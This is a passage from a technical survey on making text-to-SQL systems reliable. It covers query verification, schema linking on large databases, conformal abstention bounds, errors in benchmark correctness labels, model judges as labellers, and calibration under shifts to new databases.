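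AmbiSQL gives a language model a list of ambiguity types, with examples, and asks it to find the unclear phrases. The user then answers a multiple-choice question about each phrase, with the option to skip it or type another answer. The system rewrites the original question and checks it again for ambiguity before passing it to the SQL generator.

RTS would miss the ambiguity in the Vietnam War example, because both dates use the same column and no schema-linking error occurs. But AmbiSQL places no statistical bound on the ambiguities it misses. Its demonstration has 40 selected questions and no measured error rate, so it doesn't show how often the system would catch an ambiguity or interrupt a user needlessly.

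### Checking the finished query

Calibrating on finished queries avoids the gap between schema and SQL, because the correctness label then applies to what the user receives. The RTS team has moved in this direction. *RTS+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a demonstration version with human input during linking. The University of Toronto's *About Reliable Text to SQL* lists abstention during schema linking, SQL generation or both as a research aim, and the team followed with *Reliable End-to-End Text-to-SQL Generation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

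*Execution entropy* is a natural confidence score at this stage. It is semantic entropy with queries grouped by the results they return. Entezari Maleki and colleagues found that information from running the queries improved both agreement-based and token-probability scores.

Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, tested three ways to check a finished query. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is no longer a leading model:

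- *Direct critique* asks the model whether the query answers the question, using the same checking method as TrustSQL.
- *Round-trip critique* has one model translate the SQL back into a question without seeing the original. Another rates how well the two questions match, from 1 to 5, and accepts a rating of 4 or more.
- *Synthetic execution* has a model invent a small database and work out the right answer from it. The system runs the query on the invented data and accepts the query if the result matches.

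For the racing database, a test with laps of 10:02.500 and 1:43.762 would expose a query that sorts lap times as text, because it would pick the slower lap. The test can work even if sorting as text and sorting by duration give the same answer on the real data.

The researchers combined questions from BIRD, Spider and a third benchmark, KaggleDBQA. The net score in the table is the total points divided by the number of questions, with one point added for each correct answer and one or two subtracted for each wrong answer.

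| Checks a query must pass | Answer rate | Error rate among answers | Net score, one-point penalty | Net score, two-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27.0% | 0.459 | 0.189 |
| Direct critique | 89.5% | 23.6% | 0.473 | 0.262 |
| Round-trip critique | 82.5% | 23.2% | 0.442 | 0.251 |
| Synthetic execution | 72.2% | 20.5% | 0.426 | 0.278 |
| All three | 59.2% | 16.9% | 0.392 | 0.292 |

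Requiring queries to pass all three checks stopped nearly two-thirds of the wrong ones, but also a third of the correct ones. The system abstained on 40.8% of questions, although the minimum abstention rate for an error rate of 16.9% is only 12%. These are measured rates with no guarantee, and mistakes in the benchmarks' reference queries affect them.

The value of the checks depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Based on the published rates, using all three checks gives a better net score than using none if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 1.4 points. Above about 4.9 points, refusing every question scores better still. At TrustSQL's ten-point penalty, this system should therefore refuse every question, even with all three checks in place.

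The direct critique was much more lenient than the checker in TrustSQL's flight test. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the critique rejected only 6% of correct queries but let through 78% of wrong ones, while the flight-test checker rejected most of the correct queries and nearly all the wrong ones. The questions and SQL writers differed too, but an owner can't assume that a checking prompt will be as strict in a new system as it was in an old one.

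Alrashed and colleagues examined a sample of the wrong queries that passed both round-trip critique and synthetic execution. Common faults were leaving out a requested column and loosening a filter, for example by changing AND to OR. A loosened filter can use exactly the right tables and columns, so a linking detector would have nothing to flag. Running both checks in sequence is also slow, taking about 92 seconds on average (41 for round-trip critique and 51 for synthetic execution).

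When a system works through a question in several steps, waiting for the finished query can waste effort. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) describes a method that monitors an agent as it queries medical records and predicts whether it will answer correctly. The method can use this prediction to stop a run early or withhold its answer, but doesn't influence the agent's reasoning. The prediction is about the final answer, unlike a warning from RTS.

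### Linking on large databases

Most databases in BIRD are small enough to show to a model in full. Spider2-Snow, a harder benchmark modelled on company databases, averages 812 columns per database. *EviLink* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a linker for databases of this size.

EviLink proposes up to four different plans for writing the query and selects tables and columns for each. If *n* of *M* plans use a column, its score is the probability that a Beta(*n* + 1, *M* − *n* + 1) variable exceeds 0.5. A column used in all four plans scores 97% and counts as required, while one used in three of the four scores 81%, below the 85% cut-off, and counts as uncertain. An agent then examines the uncertain columns, for instance by looking at sample values or running a test query, and keeps any it can't rule out.

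Zheng and colleagues say that this score is not a calibrated probability that the query needs the column. A developer could still use the score to set a conformal threshold, but it takes only a few values, so ties could force the linker to pass on far more columns than the target requires.

The next table compares EviLink with three other linkers. "Complete" is the share of questions for which the linker supplied every needed column, and precision is also measured on columns. Within each benchmark, the same model wrote the SQL for all four linkers.

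| Linker | BIRD: complete | BIRD: precision | BIRD: execution accuracy | Spider2-Snow: complete | Spider2-Snow: precision | Spider2-Snow: execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA-SQL | 73.73% | 81.91% | 62.84% | 42.94% | 70.02% | 30.37% |
| AutoLink | 98.89% | 11.39% | 65.51% | 73.11% | 8.00% | 32.88% |
| APEX-SQL | 90.94% | 41.97% | 65.78% | 80.85% | 47.50% | 38.49% |
| EviLink | 93.22% | 51.58% | 66.23% | 93.04% | 26.04% | 39.07% |

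On Spider2-Snow, EviLink supplied every needed column for 63 more questions than APEX-SQL, but this led to only three more correct queries out of 517. At least 54% of the questions had a complete schema and still got a wrong query, compared with at least 27% on BIRD. Open models with 27 billion parameters wrote the SQL, so stronger models would probably make better use of a complete schema.

EviLink's success also depends on the model it uses as the linker. The share of complete schemas on Spider2-Snow fell from 93.04% with GLM-5.1 to 74.66% with the smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

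### Whether strong models still need a linker

Some researchers argue that capable models should do without a separate linker. In *The Death of Schema Linking?*, Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) found that newer models could pick out the relevant tables and columns while writing the SQL, even with a lot of irrelevant material in the prompt. An imperfect linker can remove a column the query needs, so their system skips linking whenever the whole schema fits in the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once.

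More recent tests on BIRD give this view some support. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found that none of the linking methods tested significantly improved execution accuracy. The better of its two linkers kept every needed table for 92% of questions, but the prompts contained little irrelevant text to remove. Linking shortened the average prompt from 421 tokens to 355 with one linker and 393 with the other.

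Other results favour linking. *AttnLink* reports that filtering the schema improved the SQL on Spider, BIRD and a version of Spider 2.0 with larger databases. Its linker turns a model's attention to each part of the schema into a relevance score, so a developer can choose how much to filter. In the earlier test by Chen and colleagues, perfect linking raised execution accuracy on BIRD by eight percentage points over using the full schema. A real linker loses some of that gain whenever it drops a needed column.

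The disagreement is partly about database size. On a small database, a strong model gains little from a linker and can lose a column it needs. Some company databases have thousands of tables, which may not fit in the context window, so the system needs a way to choose among them.

The owner of the three-table racing database can sensibly give a strong model the full schema. RTS would then have no list of tables to monitor, but the owner could still calibrate abstention on the finished queries. Calibrating on finished queries also works for a large database with a linker, because any linking mistake that leads to a wrong result counts as an error.

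## The correctness labels behind the bound

A system owner who calibrates on finished queries has to decide which results are wrong. On benchmarks, the label usually comes from comparing the query's result with the reference query's result on one database, the same test used to measure execution accuracy. A conformal bound then limits how often answers fail this comparison, which can differ from how often they fail to answer the user's question.

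Call an answer *wrongly accepted* if its label is "right" but the answer is wrong, and *wrongly rejected* if its label is "wrong" but the answer is right. With both counted as shares of all questions,

true overall error rate = labelled overall error rate + wrongly accepted − wrongly rejected.

In the racing example, a threshold of 8 let through 128 answers, 19 of them labelled wrong. Suppose an analyst rechecks them and finds that 14 of the 109 answers labelled right are wrong and 5 of the 19 labelled wrong are right. The true number of wrong answers is then 19 + 14 − 5 = 28, or 14% of the 199 questions, although the threshold met its 10% target under the original labels. More calibration questions would not close this gap if their labels contained the same kinds of mistakes.

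### How comparing results goes wrong

Two queries can return the same table on one database and different tables on another. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a BIRD question that asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorts `time` as text, but on the benchmark's database it returns the same driver as a corrected query that sorts by duration. The researchers then added a driver with a third lap of 11:00.365. The corrected query returns this driver, but the reference query doesn't, because the digit 1 sorts before the colon in a time such as 1:43.762.

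A faulty reference query can also cause a right answer to be marked wrong. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the mobile number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for `timmothy` and `ward`, but the database stores both names with capital letters, so the query returns nothing and a system that finds the number is marked wrong.

### One database or many

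Running both queries on many databases with the same schema but different contents exposes more accidental matches. Spider's official metric uses a *test suite* of this kind, and a query passes only if its result matches the reference query's result on every database. Liu and colleagues found 688 pairs of different Spider questions whose reference queries returned the same result on the benchmark's own database, but only three of those pairs still matched on the whole suite.

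They then tested how much the choice of labels affects a conformal bound. They ran four models specialised in SQL three times each on the 508 questions of Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of Spider's development set. They applied the abstention rule described earlier, with 50 queries per question and a 10% target. They set the threshold on a random half of the questions, measured the overall error rate on the other half, and averaged the results over 200 splits.

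One version of the system used the single database supplied with the benchmark both to group queries by their results and to label the answers, as methods that measure confidence by comparing query results usually do. The other version used the suite for both steps, with 24 to 59 extra databases per schema.

| Model | Single-database version, its own labels | Single-database version, suite labels | Suite version, suite labels | Change in answer rate with the suite version |
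|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.0% | 9.7% | −17.0 points |
| Kwai-14B | 10.0% | 18.1% | 9.8% | −13.9 points |
| Omni-32B | 9.5% | 19.0% | 9.4% | −14.1 points |
| XiYan-32B | 9.8% | 13.0% | 10.1% | −4.9 points |

Both versions had error rates close to 10% under the labels used to set their thresholds, so the conformal rule worked as intended. Under the suite's labels, however, the single-database version exceeded its target with every model. Across these tests and further ones on databases absent from calibration, switching to the suite's labels raised the measured error rate by 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points. Only the size of this increase is informative, because a query that matches on the whole suite also matches on the supplied database, so the switch could not have lowered the rate.

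Abstention did not remove most of the accidental matches. Between 3% and 11% of questions had an answer that passed on the single database and failed on the suite. Across six confidence scores, the systems still answered 61% to 95% of these questions. Two of the scores used only token probabilities, so the problem doesn't depend on measuring confidence from query results.

A developer who adopts suite labels should also regroup the queries on the suite. With groups formed on one database, none of the four models could answer any questions at any threshold without the observed error rate exceeding 5%. After regrouping, three of them could answer 56% to 63% of questions within that limit. This is probably because groups formed on one database can mix right and wrong queries, which makes group size a poor signal of correctness.

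### What SQL experts decided

Liu and colleagues also had two SQL experts judge the 1,028 distinct answers that XiYan-32B and Kwai-32B gave in one run. The experts had to run each query and saw no reference query, label or confidence score. They agreed on whether an answer was right in 98% of cases. The next table gives the overall error rate under each set of labels for the single-database version, which has a 10% target.

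| Model | Single-database labels | Suite labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

These figures use the suite label for the few questions that the experts found ambiguous or could not judge. Other ways of handling those questions and disagreements between the experts still left the expert-judged rate 6.2 to 11.9 points above the rate under the single-database labels.

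The stricter suite labels were too low for one model and too high for the other. The counts below, calculated from the published percentages, show why. They cover the pre-abstention answers on which the experts agreed.

| Suite label and expert verdict | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, right | 335 | 299 |
| Accepted, wrong | 72 | 53 |
| Rejected, right | 36 | 72 |
| Rejected, wrong | 21 | 41 |

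The experts judged only about 37% of the answers the suite rejected to be wrong for XiYan-32B, and 36% for Kwai-32B. They also judged 18% and 15% of the answers it accepted to be wrong. XiYan-32B had more wrongly accepted answers than wrongly rejected ones, so the suite made it look safer than it was. The reverse was true for Kwai-32B. The single-database labels matched the experts' judgments slightly more often than the suite labels did, on 79% versus 77% of answers for XiYan-32B and 80% versus 74% for Kwai-32B.

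#### Why more databases don't solve the problem

A test suite checks whether two queries are equivalent, but not whether the reference query answers the question. If the reference is wrong, a correct query can fail on every database, and a query that repeats the annotator's mistake can pass.

To see why the suite rejected so many answers, Liu and colleagues had an AI reviewer classify all 2,779 rejected answers from the four models. It attributed 35% to a real error in the system's query, 32% to a suspected fault in the reference query, 26% to an ambiguous question, and most of the rest to unrealistic data in the generated databases, such as one country name with several codes.

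Two other experts checked the reference queries. They found faults in 55% of the 73 questions the AI reviewer had flagged and in 20% of a sample it had examined but not flagged. From these checks, the researchers estimate that about 17.5% of the 508 questions have a faulty reference query. The two experts worked in the researchers' laboratory and knew the hypothesis, so their judgements were not fully independent.

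Checking only the rejected answers is misleading because corrections can then only lower the measured error rate. When the researchers applied the AI reviewer's verdicts to the rejected answers and left the accepted ones alone, Kwai-32B's error rate fell to 4.8%. The experts, who judged both kinds of answer, put it at 17.2%. Alrashed and colleagues found that flawed benchmark labels caused over two-thirds of their SQL generator's apparent failures, but this figure calls for the same caution because it doesn't measure how many of the apparent successes were wrong.

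The study covers one family of benchmarks, and all four models derive from one vendor's Qwen models. The experts judged outputs from only two of the four, from one run each, and the researchers had not planned the comparison of error rates before collecting the labels. The results show that the error rate can be much higher than a 10% bound, but a system's owner can't use them to work out how much to add to another system's bound.

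### Scores that match their own labels

How results are compared can affect the confidence score as well as the label. Suppose 20 of a model's 50 queries sort laps by duration and 30 sort them as text, on a database where both methods pick the same driver. All 50 queries fall into one group, so the confidence score is 100%, and the system's answer gets the label "right". If a suite includes a lap longer than ten minutes, the queries split into groups of 20 and 30. The score falls to 60%, and the system's answer, a text sort, gets the label "wrong".

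Each score fits the labels from the same databases, with high confidence for "right" and lower confidence for "wrong". Swapping the labels breaks this match. The table shows the AUROC of the largest group's share as a confidence score. The expert column covers only those questions from one run where the experts agreed and both versions returned the same query.

| Model | Databases used for grouping | Single-database labels | Suite labels | Expert labels |
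|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-32B | Single database | 0.846 | 0.743 | 0.627 |
| Kwai-32B | Suite | 0.804 | 0.839 | 0.697 |
| XiYan-32B | Single database | 0.668 | 0.653 | 0.560 |
| XiYan-32B | Suite | 0.706 | 0.744 | 0.575 |

Liu and colleagues tested four scores based on query results with each of four models. In all 16 combinations, the score had a higher AUROC when the correctness labels came from the same databases used to build the score. Scores based on token probabilities did not show this pattern.

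Expert labels help test whether a higher AUROC under matching labels reflects a better score. Under expert labels, grouping on the suite was better by 7 points on Kwai-32B. On XiYan-32B, its advantage was 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 8.3 points under the suite labels on the same questions. All four scores in the table ranked answers much less well under expert labels than under either set of automatic labels, so meeting a target for expert-judged errors would probably require far more abstention than the benchmark suggests.

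### When label errors only make a bound cautious

Some label errors do not invalidate a guarantee. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier with labels from one person per image and tested it against the majority vote of about 50 people. The individual labels differed from the majority vote on about 5% of images. With a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, compared with 90% when the calibration labels were clean.

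Coverage rose because mistaken labels usually fit the model's predictions poorly and get high nonconformity scores, which raise the cut-off and enlarge the sets. Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) state the general condition in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*. The guarantee still holds for the true labels if, for every cut-off, a noisy label is at least as likely as the true label to score above it.

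Random errors have a similar effect on abstention when most answers are right. If 109 of 128 answers are right and an annotator reverses 5% of the labels at random, then on average about five right answers are labelled wrong and one wrong answer is labelled right. The labelled error rate is then too high, so the system abstains more than it needs to.

Labelling errors that favour the common label are more dangerous. In a simulation, Einbinder and colleagues relabelled examples of the rarest class as the most frequent one, and coverage fell. An execution test that accepts plausible mistakes similarly relabels some wrong answers, the rarer class, as right. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that their systems fall outside the conditions under which label noise is harmless.

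Einbinder and colleagues also prove that no general guarantee is possible, because any label noise that changes the distribution of labels will reduce coverage for some scoring function. They tested conformal risk control on photographs with imperfect object labels, and the error rate stayed within its target. That error rate was the share of objects missing from a prediction set, so the test doesn't show whether the result holds for a system that gives one answer or abstains.

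A developer can compensate for label errors of a known maximum size by setting a stricter target. For abstention, lowering α by the largest possible share of wrongly accepted answers is enough. But under the suite labels, such answers made up 16% of XiYan-32B's judged answers and 11% of Kwai-32B's before abstention. Both figures exceed the α of 10%, so no usable target remains and the developer needs better labels.

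*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) develops calibration methods that adjust for random label errors, mainly to avoid unnecessarily large prediction sets. These methods need a realistic description of the errors, and mistakes that a model and an annotator share are not random.

### Faulty questions and reference queries in BIRD

Benchmarks other than Spider also contain errors. Using an AI agent's reports and review by SQL experts, Jin and colleagues found errors in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public reference queries (62.8%). These counts include ambiguous questions and wrong hints as well as faulty SQL, so they don't mean that more than half of the correctness labels are wrong.

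To measure the effect on scores, the researchers took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and retested 16 published systems. On average, 16 answers per system changed from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, while SFT CodeS-15B's fell from 56% to 52%. Some systems moved nine places in the ranking.

The original labels therefore overstated the error rate for most of these systems and understated it for four of the 16. Where they overstated it, a bound calibrated on them would probably have been cautious. The corrections also made some questions and hints clearer, so not all of the change came from better labels. Whether labels overstate or understate the error rate depends on the system as well as the benchmark, because a system that makes the same mistakes as the annotators gets credit for them. Two of the CodeS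 answers marked correct before the corrections and wrong after had left out `DISTINCT`, as had the original reference queries.

Faulty reference queries also affect schema linking, since a program usually extracts the list of needed tables and columns from them. For example, five BIRD questions about schools need a filter on the column `rtype` to exclude school districts, but their reference queries leave it out. A linker that correctly lists `rtype` would be labeled wrong. RTS would treat the first token of that name as a branching point and train its detector to warn about a correct choice.

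### Model judges as labellers

Free-text answers have no result table to compare, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. *SCOPE* (2026) attributes this practice to the high cost of human annotation. A bound calibrated on the judge's verdicts limits how often the judge marks an answer wrong. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the model, it will accept some of the model's most confident wrong answers.

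*Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects for a judge's mistakes by measuring them on a small set with known labels. Let TPR be the share of wrong answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of right answers it flags by mistake. A true error limit of α then corresponds to a judge-reported limit of

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

If the judge flags 60% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, a 10% limit on the true error rate becomes a 7.8% limit on the judge-reported rate. Without this correction, a judge-reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 13.8%. Developers should measure both shares on answers above the confidence threshold when applying the formula to the error rate among answers, because the judge may miss more of the confident mistakes. Both shares are estimates, so a guarantee has to account for their uncertainty.

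*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise combines a few expert labels with many from a judge to estimate a model's failure rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead lets the judge abstain. The method uses human labels to set an uncertainty threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among the judge's verdicts within a chosen limit. When the judge's uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the system searches the web for evidence. If the uncertainty is still too high, the system passes the case to a person.

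A developer could use such a judge to label a calibration set. If at most 5% of its verdicts are wrong and people label the remaining cases correctly, wrongly accepted answers make up at most 5% of all questions. If a system is calibrated to a 5% overall error rate on these labels, the limit on its true error rate is 10%, subject to the judge's failure probability. The increase can be larger for the error rate among answered questions. If the system answers only 40% of questions, all of the judge's mistakes could fall among them, adding 12.5 percentage points.

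Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used Gemini Pro for both the confidence score and the labels on Temporal Sequences. Using one model for both can also cause the same problem as execution results. A comparison of confidence scores against such labels could favour scores from the model that produced the labels.

### What to disclose with a bound

Liu and colleagues recommend naming the source of the labels used to set the threshold and of those used to test it. For database queries, this means stating which databases the developer ran the queries on and who wrote the reference queries; for free text, it means naming the judge model and its measured error rates. A developer should also say how ambiguous questions were handled and whether the confidence score came from the same databases or model as the labels.

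Running the reference queries can reveal some faults with little effort. Warning signs include an empty result, a numerical comparison on a column stored as text, and a join with no condition linking the tables. People still need to check a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers, because checking only the rejected ones misses the wrongly accepted answers that make a bound unsafe.

Suppose the owner of the racing database has a 5% bound on the share of the system's answers that are labelled wrong. An analyst then checks 100 randomly chosen answers that were labelled correct and finds no mistakes. With a failure probability of 10%, the exact binomial bound on the share of wrong answers among those labelled correct is 2.3%. The owner can add the two bounds to get a limit of 7.3% on the share of answers that the analyst would call wrong. The failure probability of this limit is the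 sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities.

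## New databases and changing questions

A system can meet a guarantee on its average error rate and still do badly on one database. Suppose 90% of a company's questions concern one database, where the system answers 5% of questions wrongly, and 10% concern another, where it answers 55% wrongly. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, so the system meets a 10% target while giving wrong answers to most questions about the second database. If half the questions later concern the second database, the overall error rate rises to 30%, even though neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

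### Why no method can protect every question

The users of the second database would prefer a promise that holds for each question separately, but nobody can give a useful one without further assumptions. For example, a method might have to keep the probability of a wrong answer at or below 10% for every kind of question, whatever the model gets wrong, including a kind that makes up only one question in 100,000. A calibration set of 1,000 questions has a 99% chance of containing none of that kind, so it would almost always look the same whether the model gets them all right or all wrong.

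If the model gets every question of a rare kind wrong, the method may answer those questions at most 10% of the time. It can't distinguish this case from one where the model gets them all right, so it can answer at most about 11% of them in that case too. Every question belongs to some such rare kind, so the method would have to abstain on nearly nine in ten questions, even with a perfect model.

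Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) study this problem for prediction sets in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. They also consider a weaker guarantee that protects only groups above a minimum size. A strict overall target is a crude way to provide it. If the overall error rate is at most 1%, a group that makes up at least a tenth of the questions has an error rate of at most 10%, even if it accounts for every mistake. Barber and colleagues prove that a method can't do much better if it has to protect every possible group of that size.

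### Calibrating by group

A developer who names the groups in advance, such as individual databases, can set a separate threshold for each. The 10% target would then apply to the second database on its own, and the system would abstain there far more often. A guarantee that covers all the groups at once needs a correction for the number of groups.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, arrange the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below, and levels of difficulty within each subject. Their method bounds the error rate among answers in four steps:

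1. Divide the failure probability δ by the number of groups in the tree.
2. Start with the smallest groups. In each, use the most lenient threshold whose exact binomial bound meets the target.
3. Calibrate each larger group only on the questions that its subgroups left unanswered.
4. For a new question, try the threshold of its smallest group first, then those of the larger groups that contain it. Abstain if the question passes none of them.

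The third step is needed because the system answers the easier questions first, at the subgroup level, so a threshold calibrated on the whole of a larger group would be too lenient for the harder questions that remain. With δ = 0.05 and five groups, each group needs at least 44 answers without a mistake to certify a 10% error target, compared with 29 for a single group.

The formal guarantee needs separate calibration data for each level of the tree. The version in the main experiments reuses the same data at every level, which adds a small allowance to δ. Both versions also test 100 thresholds and keep the most lenient one that passes, without stopping at the first failure. This leaves the same gap in the proof as in Dong and Shinnou's algorithm.

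Salem and colleagues tested three small models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, with a target error rate of 10%. They also calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and tested on a mix in which half the questions were hard and 17% were easy. The last two columns of the table show how often the measured error rate exceeded the target after this change.

| Model | Answer rate, one threshold | Answer rate, tree | Trials over target after change, one threshold | Trials over target after change, threshold per difficulty level |
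|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 15% | 11% |

The rise in errors was smaller than the 47% suggests. After the questions changed, Qwen's average error rate among answers rose from 7.0% to 9.9%, just under the target, so nearly half the trials exceeded it. Even without the change, a single threshold exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of trials, about what random variation in the test half would produce with a valid bound.

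Taking the difficulty levels from the model's own confidence score might have exaggerated the effect. When the researchers took the levels from a different model's score, the error rate still exceeded the target in 31% to 39% of trials with a single threshold, compared with 2% to 7% with separate thresholds.

This test compared one threshold with a separate one for each level, and did not include the tree. When the questions did not change, the tree brought Qwen's error rate among answers down to 1.8%, far below the 10% target, but Qwen withheld nearly half its answers. ARC Challenge also has only one subject. On MMLU-Pro, which has many, the models answered almost nothing at a 10% target. The experiments therefore do not show how well the method would work with groups such as databases.

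### Twenty databases are twenty samples

Separate thresholds can't help with a database that has no calibration questions. The tree would fall back on the threshold for all questions, and whether that threshold is safe depends on how much databases differ. The number of databases in the calibration set then matters more than the number of questions. Spider's development set has 1,034 questions from only 20 databases.

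Suppose a company has hundreds of databases, picks 20 at random and collects 100 questions on each. For another question on one of those 20, it has 2,000 calibration questions. For a database it has yet to try, the exchangeable units are the databases themselves. The company can treat the share of a database's questions that end in a wrong answer as a single loss. This share never increases with the threshold, so conformal risk control applies with *n* = 20:

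(sum of the 20 databases' error rates + 1)/21 ≤ 0.10.

The 20 databases' error rates can sum to at most 1.1, so their average can be at most 5.5%. If all 2,000 questions were exchangeable with the next one, the limit would be 199 mistakes, or nearly 10%. Collecting more questions on the same databases measures their error rates more precisely but doesn't raise the 5.5% limit. For a 5% target, the 20 databases could average at most 0.25%, and a 1% target would need at least 99 databases.

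This bounds the average over new databases, so one of them could still have a high error rate. To bound the error rate on the next database alone, the company can find, for each of the 20 databases, the lowest threshold that keeps its error rate within 10%. It then uses the 19th lowest of these thresholds, which comes from the second most difficult database. By the argument from ranks, the next database has at least a 19/21 chance, or about 90%, of staying within 10% on its own 100 questions. With 20 databases, this argument can't give a probability above 20/21, or about 95%.

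Both calculations are valid only if the next database is drawn at random from the same collection as the calibration databases. A company that calibrates on Spider and then queries its own sales records gets no guarantee from them, however many Spider databases it uses.

### Reweighting when the change is known

When the mix of questions changes in a known way, the calibration set can be adjusted to match. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives each calibration question a weight, the probability of such a question in the new stream divided by its probability in the old one. For abstention, the rule becomes

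(weight of wrong answers + weight of the new question)/(total weight, including the new question) ≤ α.

Suppose the company with two databases has 2,000 calibration questions, 1,800 on the first and 200 on the second, and expects future questions to be split evenly between them. Each question on the first database gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each on the second a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. At the old threshold, the 90 wrong answers on the first database and 110 on the second have a combined weight of 600 out of 2,000. The left-hand side is about 30%, so the rule raises the threshold. The result is less precise because the 200 questions on the second database now count for as much as the other 1,800. The weighted set is about as informative as 720 equally weighted questions.

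The method assumes that the model's error rate on each kind of question stays the same and that only the mix of questions changes. Every kind of new question must also have had some chance of appearing in the calibration set. Questions on a new database had no such chance, so no weighting can make the old questions represent them. A developer could weight by general features, such as the number of tables, but would have to assume that databases with the same features have the same error rates.

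A small labelled sample from the new source can help more than reweighting the calibration data. Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to ARC Challenge. The model answered 29% of questions with the old threshold and 38% with reweighted calibration data. It answered 56% with a threshold set on only 100 labelled ARC questions, and 70% with one set on 500.

When the test moved from one set of general-knowledge questions to another, none of these strategies produced any answers. The researchers attribute this to the difference between the datasets, but that can't explain why calibrating on the new dataset alone also failed. It is more likely that the base risk was too high to meet the target or that the confidence score was poor.

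### Bounding an unknown change

Even if the exact change is unknown, a limit on its size gives a limit on the error rate. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the distance between the distributions of old and new questions, including their correct answers, is 0.03, a system with a 10% error bound on the old questions has an overall error rate of at most 13% on the new ones.

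*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) generalises this. The user chooses a weight for each calibration point in advance, for instance giving recent points more weight. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of point *i* after scaling. The quantity *d*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the full sequence of data and the same sequence with point *i* and the new point swapped. Under exchangeability every *d*ᵢ is zero, and the usual guarantee returns. For independent points, *d*ᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two points.

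For a new database, the bound gives no useful guarantee if the distance is measured on the questions, because the old and new questions don't overlap. Comparing the distributions of the nonconformity scores is enough, and these might be similar. But that comparison requires questions with known answers on the new database, and a developer who has those can calibrate on them directly.

#### The nearest-neighbour version of RTS

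Chen and colleagues cite this theory for a variant of RTS, their detector of wrong tokens in schema linking. For each new token, the variant finds the *K* calibration tokens with the most similar hidden states. If *h*\* is the new token's hidden state and *h*ₖ a neighbour's, the neighbour's weight is

*w*ₖ = exp(−‖*h*\* − *h*ₖ‖²/τ),

where a larger τ makes the weight fall more slowly with distance. The variant divides each weight by 1 plus the sum of all *K*, and sets the cut-off so that neighbours with scores below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α.

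The bound above assumes weights fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover this variant. Its proof swaps the new point with a calibration point and relies on the weights staying the same. In this variant, the new token determines which tokens are used and how much weight each gets, so a swap would change the weights.

The variant does respond sensibly to unfamiliar tokens. At α = 0.10, the neighbours' scaled weights must add up to at least 0.9, which requires their original weights to total at least 9, or an average of 0.45 across 20 neighbours. If a token from a new database lies far from every calibration token, the total falls short and no cut-off qualifies. The prediction set must then contain both labels, and the layer votes for a warning.

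τ sets the distance that triggers a warning, and a poor choice could produce constant warnings or almost none. Most neighbours will also be ordinary tokens, so the variant still gives no guarantee on branching points. Chen and colleagues give no values for *K* or τ and don't compare the variant with the standard rule.

### What happened on new databases and datasets

Chen and colleagues assume that the training and test distributions match, and they don't address drift. But within both Spider and BIRD, no database appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets, so every test used databases the detector hadn't seen in training. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the detector transfers to new databases than Chen and colleagues claim, but they can't confirm the guarantee, because the tests didn't meet its assumption.

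The next table shows the share of the linker's wrong lists that RTS stopped, calculated from the published rates for the version that stops at every warning.

| Test questions | Wrong table lists stopped | Wrong column lists stopped |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD development | 96% | 93% |
| Spider development | 98% | 82% |
| Spider test | 96% | 82% |

The detector remained useful on new databases from the same benchmark. How much its performance dropped is unknown, because Chen and colleagues don't report results on held-out questions about the training databases. BIRD's development questions cover only 11 databases, and without separate results for each, poor performance on one of them would go unnoticed.

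#### Thresholds that carried over

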